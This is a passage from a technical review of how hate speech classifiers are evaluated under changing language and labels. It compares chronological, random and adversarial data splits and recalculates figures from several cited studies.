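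New words and spellings are mostly covariate shift too. A classifier trained before a slur was coined has to classify sentences containing it by their other words.

Old words can also take on new meanings. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, mention "gammon", which meant ham before it became a political insult. A post calling someone a gammon now needs a different label than it once would have, which is concept shift. Posts about the meat keep their old label, so a filter that flags every use of the word will flag them by mistake. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, list 19 English words that have gained a derogatory sense and kept their ordinary one, including "snowflake", "karen" and "curry".

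Words can also lose a hateful sense, for example when the people a slur targets start using it for themselves. The HALTT list contains no such cases, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. Its older texts are newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, which rarely used slurs, so the method could hardly find a word that was once hateful and no longer is.

Finally, labelling standards change. Platforms rewrite their policies, and according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), annotators' judgments of abusive language shift even from one labelling session to the next. Such changes cause concept shift even when the posts stay the same. Tests on dated posts usually don't detect this shift because annotators tend to label a whole collection at about the same time, so a post from 2013 might be labelled by the standards of several years later.

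### Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones

Jin and colleagues sorted hateful and non-hateful posts by date separately. They used the first 70% of each class for training, the next 15% for choosing settings and the last 15% for testing, so every part had the same share of hateful posts. With the simplest chronological split, which trains on all posts before a cutoff date and tests on those after it, that share may differ between the training and test posts, and the difference alone would change the score.

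The drawback is that each class has its own cutoff date. If most hateful posts were written late in the period, some hateful training posts will be newer than some harmless test posts, which could never happen in real use.

They compared this split with a random one on five datasets. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs, for RoBERTa on the English datasets and for versions of BERT on the others. The last column gives the change for logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler classifier.

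| Dataset | Language | Period | Random | Chronological | Change | Change, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | English | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | −16.9 | −16.0 |
| Sanguinetti | Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | −9.7 | −3.7 |
| Pereira | Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Jiang | Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| Founta | English | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

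Little can change in ten days, so the Founta result roughly shows how much scores differ for reasons other than time. The Italian loss is much larger but uncertain. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that each Italian test set had only about 79 hateful tweets, so recall has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how the posts were found. The Chinese dataset consists of comments on posts that matched general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and its later comments still use that vocabulary. Logistic regression did lose 4.5 points, so the vocabulary was not completely stable. The length of the period does not explain the results, because BERT lost less than a point on a dataset covering eight years.

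### A cooking programme in the test set

Much of the drop in performance on the Waseem and Hovy data seems to come from one television programme. The collectors' search terms included the Australian cooking contest *My Kitchen Rules*, and tweets about it appear only near the end of the period. In the training part of the chronological split, the words most closely associated with hateful tweets include "sexist", "women" and "islam". In the test part, the top two are "kat" (a contestant's name) and the programme's hashtag.

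Jin and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 hate speech and toxicity datasets. It found 84% of the hateful tweets in the random test set but only 40% in the chronological one, although its precision on hateful tweets rose from 83% to 88%. It recognised insults to contestants that contained words like "girls", but missed tweets that merely called Kat horrible or wished her off the programme. The annotators, who knew the programme, had labelled those tweets sexist. Other annotators might well have disagreed, so some of the misses may be due more to the labels than to the classifier.

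The 17-point loss does not measure how fast English changes, because the search terms determined how much of the dataset was about the programme. A classifier running on all of Twitter would have received far fewer tweets about it.

Jin and colleagues checked whether one test set was harder than the other by prompting OpenAssistant, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to label the same test tweets without training it on the dataset. Its macro-F1 was 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the chronological one. The later tweets were easier for this model, perhaps because 8.4% of them contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random set. The fall in RoBERTa's score therefore can't be explained by the later tweets being harder in themselves.

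Removing topic words narrowed the gap between the two splits mainly by lowering the random-split score, and did little to improve the classifier on later tweets. The most thorough removal reduced the loss for the version of RoBERTa with extra training from 12.9 points to 9.7, because it lowered the random-split score by 5.9 points and the chronological score by only 2.6. A narrower removal, mostly of names and hashtags from the programme, lowered the random-split score from 87.6 to 85.0 but barely changed the chronological score (74.7 to 75.0), so the names had been helping the classifier only when both parts of the dataset contained them.

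A few people wrote most of the hateful tweets, so splitting the data by date also partly splits it by author. If someone tweeted mainly in 2015, most of their tweets would be in the test set, and both the author and the topic would be new to the classifier. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare recall on later tweets by people who also appear in the training data with recall on later tweets by everyone else.

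### Some years are harder than others

In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. A version of Llama 3 trained on a separate set of tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 88.4 on tweets from 2022 but only 57.9 on those from 2013. On their own, these scores suggest that performance drops by about 30 points when the test tweets are nine years older.

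| Model | Score on 2013 | Score on 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained on 2020–2023 | 57.9 | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3, trained on all ten years | 64.0 | 90.3 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted without training | 59.9 | 90.6 | 30.7 |

But a model trained on tweets from every year, including 2013, had nearly the same gap, and so did GPT-5, which was not trained on either dataset. The 2013 tweets seem to be harder for any model. Bokaei and colleagues found that tweets from the early years had a more varied vocabulary. The distance in time may account for about 4 of the 30 points, but even that estimate is uncertain because each year's test set has only about 200 tweets.

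Jin and colleagues changed the training set and the test set together, so their result depends heavily on the OpenAssistant check. The *Wild-Time* benchmark avoided this problem by testing differently trained models on the same late examples.

### Six years of comments from Singapore

Prompted language models can get worse at detecting hate speech over time, even though they have not been fitted to one period's hate speech dataset. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 English Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. The comments come from a collection that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. Over the six years, most of the models got worse at detecting hateful comments and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o performed best, but its F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.76 in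 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on old associations between words and miss newer ones.

There is a simpler explanation. F1 on the hateful class falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. The paper gives no yearly class counts, but its scores reveal them indirectly. Suppose a model never flags anything and a share p of the comments is non-hateful. On the non-hateful class its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

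F1 = 2p / (1 + p), which gives p = F1 / (2 − F1)

FLAN-T5-small, a small instruction-following model, had an F1 of zero on hateful comments in every year, so it seems to have flagged almost nothing. Its F1 on non-hateful comments rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022. If it flagged nothing, the F1 formula implies that the share of hateful comments fell from about 50% to 29%.

Once the hateful share is known, a model's two F1 scores are enough to work out its recall and false-positive rate. Let E be the share of comments that the model gets wrong, TP the share that it correctly flags and TN the share that it correctly passes. Then

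TP / E = F1(hateful) / (2 − 2 · F1(hateful))

TN / E = F1(non-hateful) / (2 − 2 · F1(non-hateful))

and TP + TN + E = 1. Dividing TP by the hateful share gives recall. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Year | Hateful share (inferred) | F1, hateful (published) | Recall (inferred) | False-positive rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 81% | 31% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 88% | 36% |
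| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 87% | 36% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 81% | 34% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 85% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |

GPT-4o found about the same proportion of the hateful comments in 2022 as in 2017. If only the share of hateful comments had changed, and its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 in 2022 would have been about 0.635. The change in that share therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in F1, and a higher false-positive rate accounts for the rest. But the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of about 120 comments, half of them harmless, in which case the margin of error on the 2017 false-positive rate would be about 12 points.

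The paper's example of decline is mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But by the same calculation, its recall was 49% and its false-positive rate was 44% in both years. Some other models do seem to have got worse. FLAN-T5-large's recall fell from 79% to 70%, though chance could also explain a drop of that size with so few comments from 2017.

This is an inference from published scores, and counting the dataset's labels for each year would show whether it is correct. Two other models had an F1 of zero on hateful comments in some years, and their scores imply hateful shares within 2 points of those in the table. The falling share may reflect how the researchers sampled the comments rather than a change in how people in Singapore talk on Reddit.

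### New words and the ranking of models

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word of similar meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A model should therefore give both versions the same label. Six of the 20 models labelled the two versions differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective API in 2.9%.

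These results are weak evidence of whether models recognise new kinds of hate speech, because most of the new words, and most of the sentences, are harmless. The scores of models that flagged almost nothing imply that only about 6% of the sentences are hateful. The experiment also has no control in which an ordinary synonym replaces the word, so a model whose predictions change easily with any rewording would appear to have trouble with new vocabulary.

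The paper's broadest claim is that ordinary benchmarks do not predict which models will do well as language changes. The paper compares the 20 models' rankings on four benchmarks without dates, including HateCheck and HateXplain, with their rankings in the two experiments. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The reported correlations run from −0.15 to −0.28 for the Singapore comments and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the sentences with new words. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so even as reported, the correlations would not show that the rankings conflict.

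The reported correlations also don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 for the Singapore comments and 0.57 to 0.68 for the new words, and none of the intervals includes zero. The reported correlations between benchmarks don't match the scores either. The paper reports 0.39 between HateCheck and a benchmark called Dynabench, while its scores give 0.93.

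On these data, benchmarks without dates predicted the ranking on dated comments fairly well, partly because several of the 20 models are nearly useless on every test and so rank low on all of them. The benchmarks were worse at predicting which models would rank highest. GPT-4o came first on the Singapore comments but eleventh on one of the four benchmarks, and a model trained on posts written to fool earlier classifiers came first on HateCheck but ninth on the Singapore comments.

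### Recent data or more data

If performance declines because topics change, newer training data should help more than extra old data. In a study summarised by Jin and colleagues, Florio and colleagues tested this in 2020 on Italian tweets about immigrants. They compared adding new posts to the existing training set with using a sliding window that also dropped the oldest posts. Training data from closer to the test period greatly improved performance, but more data alone did not. News events strongly affect what people tweet about immigrants, so old examples go out of date quickly.

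The Persian results show a limit to this. Llama 3 scored 90.3 on tweets from 2022 after training on about 8,000 tweets from all ten years, but 79.3 after training on about 800 from 2022 alone. For 2013, the scores were 64.0 and 41.4. A few hundred tweets were too few to learn from, even when they came from the right year. The two findings are compatible if a team first needs enough examples of any age, and then gains more from replacing old examples than from adding to them.

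Training on other hate speech datasets may help too. The version of RoBERTa trained on 11 of them lost 12.9 points in the chronological split of the Waseem and Hovy data, compared with 16.9 for ordinary RoBERTa. But the comparison is unfair if the 11 included Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which was among the best known, because the model would already have been trained on the later tweets and their labels.

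### Rapid decline in other tasks

A falling F1 can be hard to interpret when prevalence also changes, but AUC does not depend on prevalence. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) used AUC to track a BERT classifier that predicted whether questions on the Stack Exchange forums would be among the most viewed 40% or the least viewed 40%. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks. Guessing gives 0.5, so some of the patterns it had learned to associate with popular questions had come to predict unpopular ones.

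When Fono and colleagues retrained the classifier every 13 weeks on all the data so far, AUC jumped to around 0.80 at each retraining and otherwise mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. Retraining helped a great deal, but much of the gain disappeared before the next round.

Hate speech classifiers probably do not decline this fast. The labels here are view counts, which reflect what interested people that week, so a question with the same wording can be popular one month and ignored the next. This is an extreme case of concept shift, whereas most hateful sentences are still hateful a year later.

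Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found a milder effect in language models that answer users' requests. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, one on older requests and one on data that also included newer requests, and had GPT-4o judge which gave better answers to the newest requests. In one example, a model trained on requests from the first months of the data lost 53% of its comparisons with one whose data ended four months later, and tied 15%. The loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. The requests also differed far less between periods than between regions, with an average similarity of 0.54 across time and 0.05 across regions, where lower values mean a larger shift.

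### What a past decline can predict

A chronological split measures a single change from one period to the next. It can show that a classifier depends on passing topics, and which errors increase when those topics change. On the Waseem and Hovy data, the classifier with extra training missed many more hateful tweets, but the tweets it flagged were, if anything, more likely to be hateful. A platform with a similar classifier should worry more about missing new hate speech than about an increase in false alarms.

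A team can't use this split to project a rate of decline, because the next decline depends on the next event. The 17-point drop over 33 months averages about half a point a month, but nothing suggests that it was steady. The test period included a new topic, and the classifier would probably have scored much better if the period had ended before the programme began.

Repeating the test at several dates gives a better idea of how much the results vary. A team with three years of labelled posts could train on the first year and test on the next quarter, then move the cutoff forward by a quarter and repeat, for eight results in all. Each test should leave as long a gap between the training and test posts as the team will face in practice, since labelling and training take time. The team should report recall and the false-positive rate along with F1, so that a change in the prevalence of hate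 speech is not mistaken for a change in the classifier.

If the eight drops in recall range from 1 to 9 points, and the next quarter is as likely as any of those eight to be the worst, the chance that its drop exceeds 9 points is 1 in 9. With K past results, the chance is 1/(K + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. The calculation does assume that the order of the quarters carries no information, which is a weaker form of the i.i.d. assumption applied to whole periods instead of single posts. A war, a change of ownership that brings banned users back, or a new moderation policy would violate this assumption. The calculation also doesn't show how far beyond 9 points the next drop could go.

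Changes in labelling standards need a separate test, because a team can't detect them from old posts and their old labels alone. The team can have its current annotators relabel a few hundred posts from each earlier year under the current policy, without showing them the old labels. If the annotators disagree with the old labels more often for older posts, some of the training labels are wrong under the current policy, and adding more posts from those years with their old labels would make the problem worse.

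## Splitting one dataset so that the test set differs from the training set

Splitting a dataset by author or date requires information that many hate speech datasets leave out. A team that has only texts and labels can still choose test posts that differ from the training posts in other ways, such as length or wording. This needs no new annotation, but the score depends on how the team chooses the posts, and researchers disagree about whether it predicts performance on future inputs better than the score from a random split.

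The argument involves four kinds of split. A random split shuffles the dataset before dividing it, so researchers can repeat it with new shuffles. A standard split is one fixed division that researchers reuse. A heuristic split follows a simple rule, such as putting the longest texts in the test set. An adversarial split uses an algorithm to make the test set unlike the training set.

### Twenty random splits instead of one standard split

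The dispute began when Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, asked whether the system that scores highest on the standard split is better than the others. They retrained six taggers, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had long tested taggers on the same sections of *Wall Street Journal* text, and most published only taggers that beat the previous record, so some of the records could reflect quirks of those sections.

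On the standard split, the Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of words correctly and the LAPOS tagger 97.22%, a difference of about 170 words out of 129,654. Gorman and Bedrick compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that exactly one of the two taggers got right. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of those words. By this test, the Stanford tagger's lead was significant. On 20 random splits of the same text, its lead was significant only once, and it did worse than LAPOS on two. Some of this change is due to the stricter threshold Gorman and Bedrick used to correct for running 20 tests. But on a re-annotated version of the text, the Stanford tagger did worse on 14 of the 20 splits.

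Random splits are suitable for comparing two systems because the comparison doesn't need accurate absolute scores. If test sentences that resemble training sentences add 5 points to both systems' scores, the difference between the systems stays the same. Repeating the random split also shows how much a result depends on the particular split. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the idea with a Bayesian method that combines cross-validation results from several datasets. It estimates how likely one system is to outperform another, and how likely the two are to be practically equivalent.

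Gorman and Bedrick got slightly higher scores on the random splits than on the standard split, and suspected this was because they had shuffled sentences instead of whole articles. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and once in the test set. Shuffling sentences would scatter that article across both sets, much as a random split scatters the comments of one conversation.

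### Seven tasks and newly collected data

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, asked instead how well a system will do on new text that its users would expect it to handle. They argued that random and standard splits both overstate this performance. To test this, they trained systems for seven language tasks and compared the scores from several kinds of split with scores on new data from similar sources, such as another news agency's articles or tweets from a later day.

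Their heuristic split put roughly the longest 10% of texts in the test set. Their adversarial split used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that texts in one collection would have to move to turn it into another. Finding the split with the greatest distance between training and test sets would take too much computation, so they approximated it by picking a text at random, putting its nearest neighbours in the test set, and training on the rest. They averaged the results of five such splits.

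The tasks differ in difficulty, so most of the scores are error reductions, which show how much of a baseline's error the system removes. If the system's performance is p and the baseline's is b, then

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline for most tasks is random guessing. For headline generation, it is a program that copies the article's first sentence. For translation quality, the figures are prediction errors, so higher is worse.

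| Task | Random split | Longest texts | Wasserstein split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging words | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
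| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. If they were equally likely to underestimate it, the chance of this happening would be only 1 in 128. The length-based split overestimated performance on five tasks and the Wasserstein split on four. Testing on the longest texts gave higher scores than a random split for the emoji and news tasks, perhaps because a longer tweet or headline contains more clues.

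Søgaard and colleagues compared the methods by mean squared error, the average squared difference between a split's score and the score on new data. The error was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial Wasserstein splits, so the adversarial method seems clearly better.

That order depends on the two probing tasks, which test what information the language model BERT stores about a sentence. These tasks account for 88% of the random splits' total squared error. Their new data are also the most questionable, because the original sentences came from a collection of mostly recent fiction and the new ones came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly much older. The table shows the averages recalculated from the published scores without these tasks.

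| Tasks included | Random | Longest texts | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, as published | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Without the two probing tasks | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Without translation quality as well | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Without the probing tasks, random and Wasserstein splits are almost equally good, with typical errors of about 7 points each, and length-based splits are the worst. One could also argue for leaving out translation quality, because its figures are on a different scale. Random splits then give the closest estimates, although the Wasserstein splits' error on the remaining four tasks comes almost entirely from the emoji task. Seven tasks are too few to settle which kind of split gives the best estimate, but they do support the narrower finding that random splits are usually too optimistic.

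Søgaard and colleagues also found a case in which someone relying on a random split would choose the wrong system. Their tagger had a final layer that took neighbouring labels into account. Removing the layer lowered the score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on new data from 0.927 to 0.930. They report that the second difference, though small, is significant. This matters for Gorman and Bedrick's position because it shows that a random split can inflate one system's score more than another's.

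Even the adversarial test sets were often easier than new data, but this doesn't rule out covariate shift as the cause of the loss, as they argued it did. Their algorithm holds out the texts most similar to a randomly chosen one, which may not be the hardest split. New data can also include kinds of text missing from the dataset, which is still covariate shift if the labelling standard stays the same. Since new data is often harder than an adversarial split, a team can't treat its score on that split as the worst it could get.

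Their own first choice was to collect several independent test sets. They recommended biased splits only for teams that can't do so.

### Rare sentences in the test set

Later methods replaced length with other properties. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, put the most unusual texts in the test set. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate how probable each word of a text is given the words before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the text's score:

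s(x) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The texts with the lowest scores go into the test set. Each additional word lowers a text's score, so this method favours long texts. A variant first groups texts by length, then takes the least likely ones from each group. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the plain method lowered accuracy by 12.6 points compared with a random split, and the variant lowered it by 7.3 points, so length accounted for a good part of the difficulty.

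Another task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The language model ELECTRA got 91.0% right on random splits and 82.6% on likelihood splits, so its error rate almost doubled. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%, so some of the model's drop in accuracy probably comes from ambiguous or badly labelled sentences that no system could be expected to get right.

Godbole and Jia then reversed the split, training on unusual texts and testing on common ones. The two sets differed just as much as before, but ELECTRA's accuracy in the length-controlled version rose to 97.4%, well above its score on a random split. The original split was therefore hard because the test texts were rare, not because they differed from the training texts.

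A likelihood split of a hate speech dataset would probably fill the test set with misspellings, slang and coded insults, which a moderation team would want to test a classifier on. The test set would also include garbled posts and posts that make sense only in context, which annotators label least reliably.

### Holding out a region of a hate speech dataset

Züfle and colleagues used a trained classifier to determine which hate speech posts are alike, rather than choosing a property such as length or likelihood themselves. Their first dataset was the Reddit conversations described earlier, which contain 22,317 comments, 23.5% of them hateful. Their second was HateXplain, whose posts are labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They set aside 10% of each dataset for later checks before splitting the rest.

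Züfle and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to classify the posts. The model turns each post into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and bases its prediction on that list. After fine-tuning, posts that the model treats alike have similar representations. Distances between very long lists can be misleading, so they also tried compressing each representation to 10, 50 or 200 numbers. One way was to add a narrow layer to the model, which forces it to keep only the most useful information.

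The next step was to group the posts with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each post to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its posts, and repeats until the groups settle. It looks for the groups that minimise

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μ₍c₍ᵢ₎₎‖²

where zᵢ is the representation of post i and μ₍c₍ᵢ₎₎ is the centre of its group. The researchers ran it for every k from 3 to 50.

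They then moved groups into a test set containing 10% of the posts, with the same class proportions as the training set so that prevalence couldn't affect the comparison. They did this in two ways.

Subset-Sum-Split looks for a combination of whole groups with the right number of posts in each class. Suppose the test set needs 200 hateful and 800 harmless posts, a tenth of each class in the dataset. A group with 150 hateful and 100 harmless posts and another with 50 hateful and 700 harmless posts would together match exactly. When no combination fits exactly, the method takes the closest one and fills the gap with posts from another group. The chosen groups can be far apart.

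Closest-Split holds out a single connected region. It starts with the group furthest from all the others and adds neighbouring groups as long as the total stays within the target size. It then adds individual posts, nearest first, until the test set is full.

Finally, they trained new models on the remaining posts and tested them on the held-out ones. On random splits of the Reddit data, four language models had an F1 of about 82 on the hateful class. On Subset-Sum-Split their scores fell significantly, but the size of the drop varied a lot with the random starting points of the clustering. On Closest-Split their scores were mostly between 0 and 25, lower than the 38 that a program would get by flagging every comment. On HateXplain, macro-F1 fell by about 36 points, from around 65 to the level of random guessing or below.

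### Why the classifiers failed

Züfle and colleagues checked whether a training set with a whole region missing was still good enough to learn from. On the HateXplain posts they had set aside at the start, models trained on the Closest-Split training set did about as well as models trained on a random split, so the Closest-Split models had learned the task.

The check is weaker evidence about performance on new data, because the posts came from the same dataset and the researchers had already used them to choose model settings. One would also expect the same result even from a classifier with a serious blind spot. If a classifier is right about 90% of posts outside one region of the data but only 30% inside it, and that region holds a tenth of the posts, its accuracy on a random sample is still 84%. An adversarial split can expose the low accuracy in such a region, which a random split hides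 in the overall average.

A split built from one model's representations was also hard for the other three models, though slightly less so than for the model used to build it. All four are close relatives of BERT, so this result doesn't show that the same posts would be hard for a very different system.

Surface features only partly explained how much performance dropped. On HateXplain, performance dropped less when test posts shared more words with training posts (correlation −0.51) and more when test posts contained more rare words (0.44). On the Reddit data, neither feature had a significant correlation with the drop. The only significant correlation there, 0.47, was with the number of hate keyword categories that were scarce in the training set. A correlation of about 0.5 explains about a quarter of the variation. The calculations also included random splits, whose drop is zero by definition,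 so the correlations partly reflect the overall difference between random and adversarial splits.

The method's use of labels may explain more. In a fine-tuned model's representations, hateful posts mostly lie near each other, and so do harmless ones. But the test set must contain both classes in fixed proportions, all from one region. If the outlying region is mostly harmless, the hateful posts that fill the quota will tend to be the ones closest to harmless posts, and those are the hardest to classify. Züfle and colleagues' plot of one HateXplain split fits this account. The held-out posts formed a mixed pocket between the normal and hateful regions. F1 was 47 for hateful posts and 38 for normal ones, but only 12 for offensive posts, which were further from the rest of their class. Representations from a model without fine-tuning, which contain no information about the labels, did not produce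 such hard splits.

Some of the posts in such a pocket may be there because their labels are wrong. HateXplain has many questionable labels, and an adversarial split could concentrate them in the test set. Unlike Godbole and Jia, Züfle and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on their hard examples. Having new annotators label a few hundred of the held-out posts would show how much of the 36-point loss a perfect classifier could avoid.

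### Test sets that are different but no harder

Researchers long had to write their own code for each of these methods, which made the methods hard to compare. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 ways of splitting a dataset in one software library, including versions of the methods above. They tested several on five text classification datasets, none about hate speech. They trained a simple classifier on sentence representations from a general-purpose model and measured balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes. The table shows the drop in points compared with a random split.

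| How the method chooses test texts | TREC (question types) | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (topics) | CLINC-150 (user requests) | DBpedia (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the average text | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Graph cut: least similarity between the two sets | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Texts whose label is unusual in their cluster, and their neighbours | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
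| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Greatest mean discrepancy | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

The graph-cut split of SST-2 did not lower accuracy, even though the training and test sentences were almost perfectly distinguishable. Larson and Shah trained another classifier to tell which side of the split a sentence was on, and it had an AUC of 0.995. The split had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, with averages of 7.2 and 15.3 words, and the sentiment classifier was about equally good at both. A different mix of texts lowers accuracy only if the classifier does worse on the texts that become more common.

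The same holds for the whole method in the last row, which splits the data to make maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two samples differ, as large as possible. It lowered scores by at most 5 points, and by almost nothing on three of the datasets. A team therefore can't judge how hard a test is by measuring how far the test set is from the training set.

Holding out whole clusters lowered scores by between 4 and 14 points, far less than Züfle and colleagues found. The tasks differ, and Larson and Shah's clusters also came from representations that had not been fine-tuned on the labels. The third method in the table, which does use the labels, starts with texts whose label is in the minority in their cluster, such as a hateful post among mostly harmless ones. It was the hardest on three of the five datasets, which fits the idea that Closest-Split is so hard because it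 selects posts that resemble the opposite class.

The drop on SST-2 ranges from 0 to 29 points depending on the splitting method, so no single number should be called the classifier's out-of-distribution performance. Researchers can also easily make a rival's model look bad through their choice of method. Larson and Shah recommend using more than one method, always reporting the random-split score too, and stating the methods, their settings and the random seeds.

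### Evidence in favour of random splits

In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) tested both sides' claims on the task of splitting words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used 19 languages and four models. For each language, they first set aside part of the data as a "new" sample. They divided the rest into training and test sets, either at random or with a Wasserstein split, and checked which test set better predicted results on the new sample. They ran the experiment once with new samples chosen at random and once with new samples chosen to differ from the rest. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four models.

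| New sample | Split of the remaining data | F1 on test set | F1 on new sample | Same ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 91.5% |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90.3% |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.68 | 0.53 | 78.7% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.47 | 75.8% |

When the new sample was random, the random split predicted the score on it almost exactly, as the i.i.d. assumption implies, while the adversarial split underestimated it by 5 points. When the new sample was adversarial, both splits overestimated the score, the random split by 15 points and the adversarial split by 9.

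The last column supports Gorman and Bedrick, because random splits preserved the order of the models slightly more often in both experiments. But the differences are only 1 and 3 percentage points, and the order was easy to preserve because the best model led the next by about 12 points on random splits in most of the languages. The "new" samples also came from the same datasets as the training words, so the study can't show how well either method predicts results on data from another source.

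Rankings are less reliable when all the models have high scores. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) trained 112 versions of a model on sensor readings, not text. Their median precision was 0.99 on a random split, 0.80 on new devices and 0.53 on new people. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on the random split, higher scorers tended to do worse on the other two tests (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65), so picking the top scorer would have been worse than picking a version at random. Hate speech classifiers rarely score so close to perfect, but models within 2 points of each other on a held-out test have differed by 14 points on another dataset.

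Liu and Dorr's results also show a disadvantage of adversarial splits. Models trained on the data left after an adversarial split did worse on new samples than models trained after a random split, by 1.5 points on random samples and almost 6 on adversarial ones. Holding out a whole region of the data removes examples the model could have learned from. Larson and Shah therefore advise training a model on all the data before using it, so the model in use is never quite the one that was tested.

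### What an adversarial score estimates

The two sides have moved closer together since 2019. Søgaard, the lead author of the attack on random splits, later reviewed 257 papers with two colleagues in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026). They conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that "there is no one right answer". A random split suits a team that expects more posts like those it has, but a team that wants to find weaknesses needs a harder test set.

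An adversarial score estimates how well a classifier would do on one particular kind of post if its training data had contained almost none. Züfle and colleagues write that their splits are likely to underestimate performance in real use, and they advise against treating the results as representative of it. To forecast performance from such a score, a team would also need to know how common unfamiliar posts will be. Suppose recall is 85% on familiar kinds of hate speech and 20% on a held-out kind. If 5% of the hate speech on a platform is as unfamiliar as the held-out kind, overall recall will be about 82%. If 40% is, it will be 59%. The team can measure the 20% recall using the split, but it can't tell from the dataset whether 5% or 40% is closer to the true share of unfamiliar hate speech.

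Adversarial splits can also be too easy, because both sides of any split share the same search terms, annotators and definition of hate speech. For example, the Waseem and Hovy dataset has few ordinary tweets about football, so even the hardest split would not have revealed how often a classifier trained on it wrongly flags such tweets.

The held-out posts may be more useful to a developer than the score. Reading a hundred misclassified posts can show whether they share a target group, a style of insult or a labelling problem, and the team can then collect more posts of that kind or correct the labels. Another quick check is to prompt a language model that has not been trained on the dataset to label both the random and the adversarial test sets. If its score also drops sharply on the adversarial set, the posts are probably hard in themselves or badly labelled. If it doesn't, a gap in the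 training data is the more likely cause, and new examples should help.

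## Test cases written to expose errors

Researchers can also write posts that a dataset lacks, such as ones that quote a slur to object to it. They work from a list of known difficulties, edit existing test posts, or try to fool a particular classifier.

### Building HateCheck

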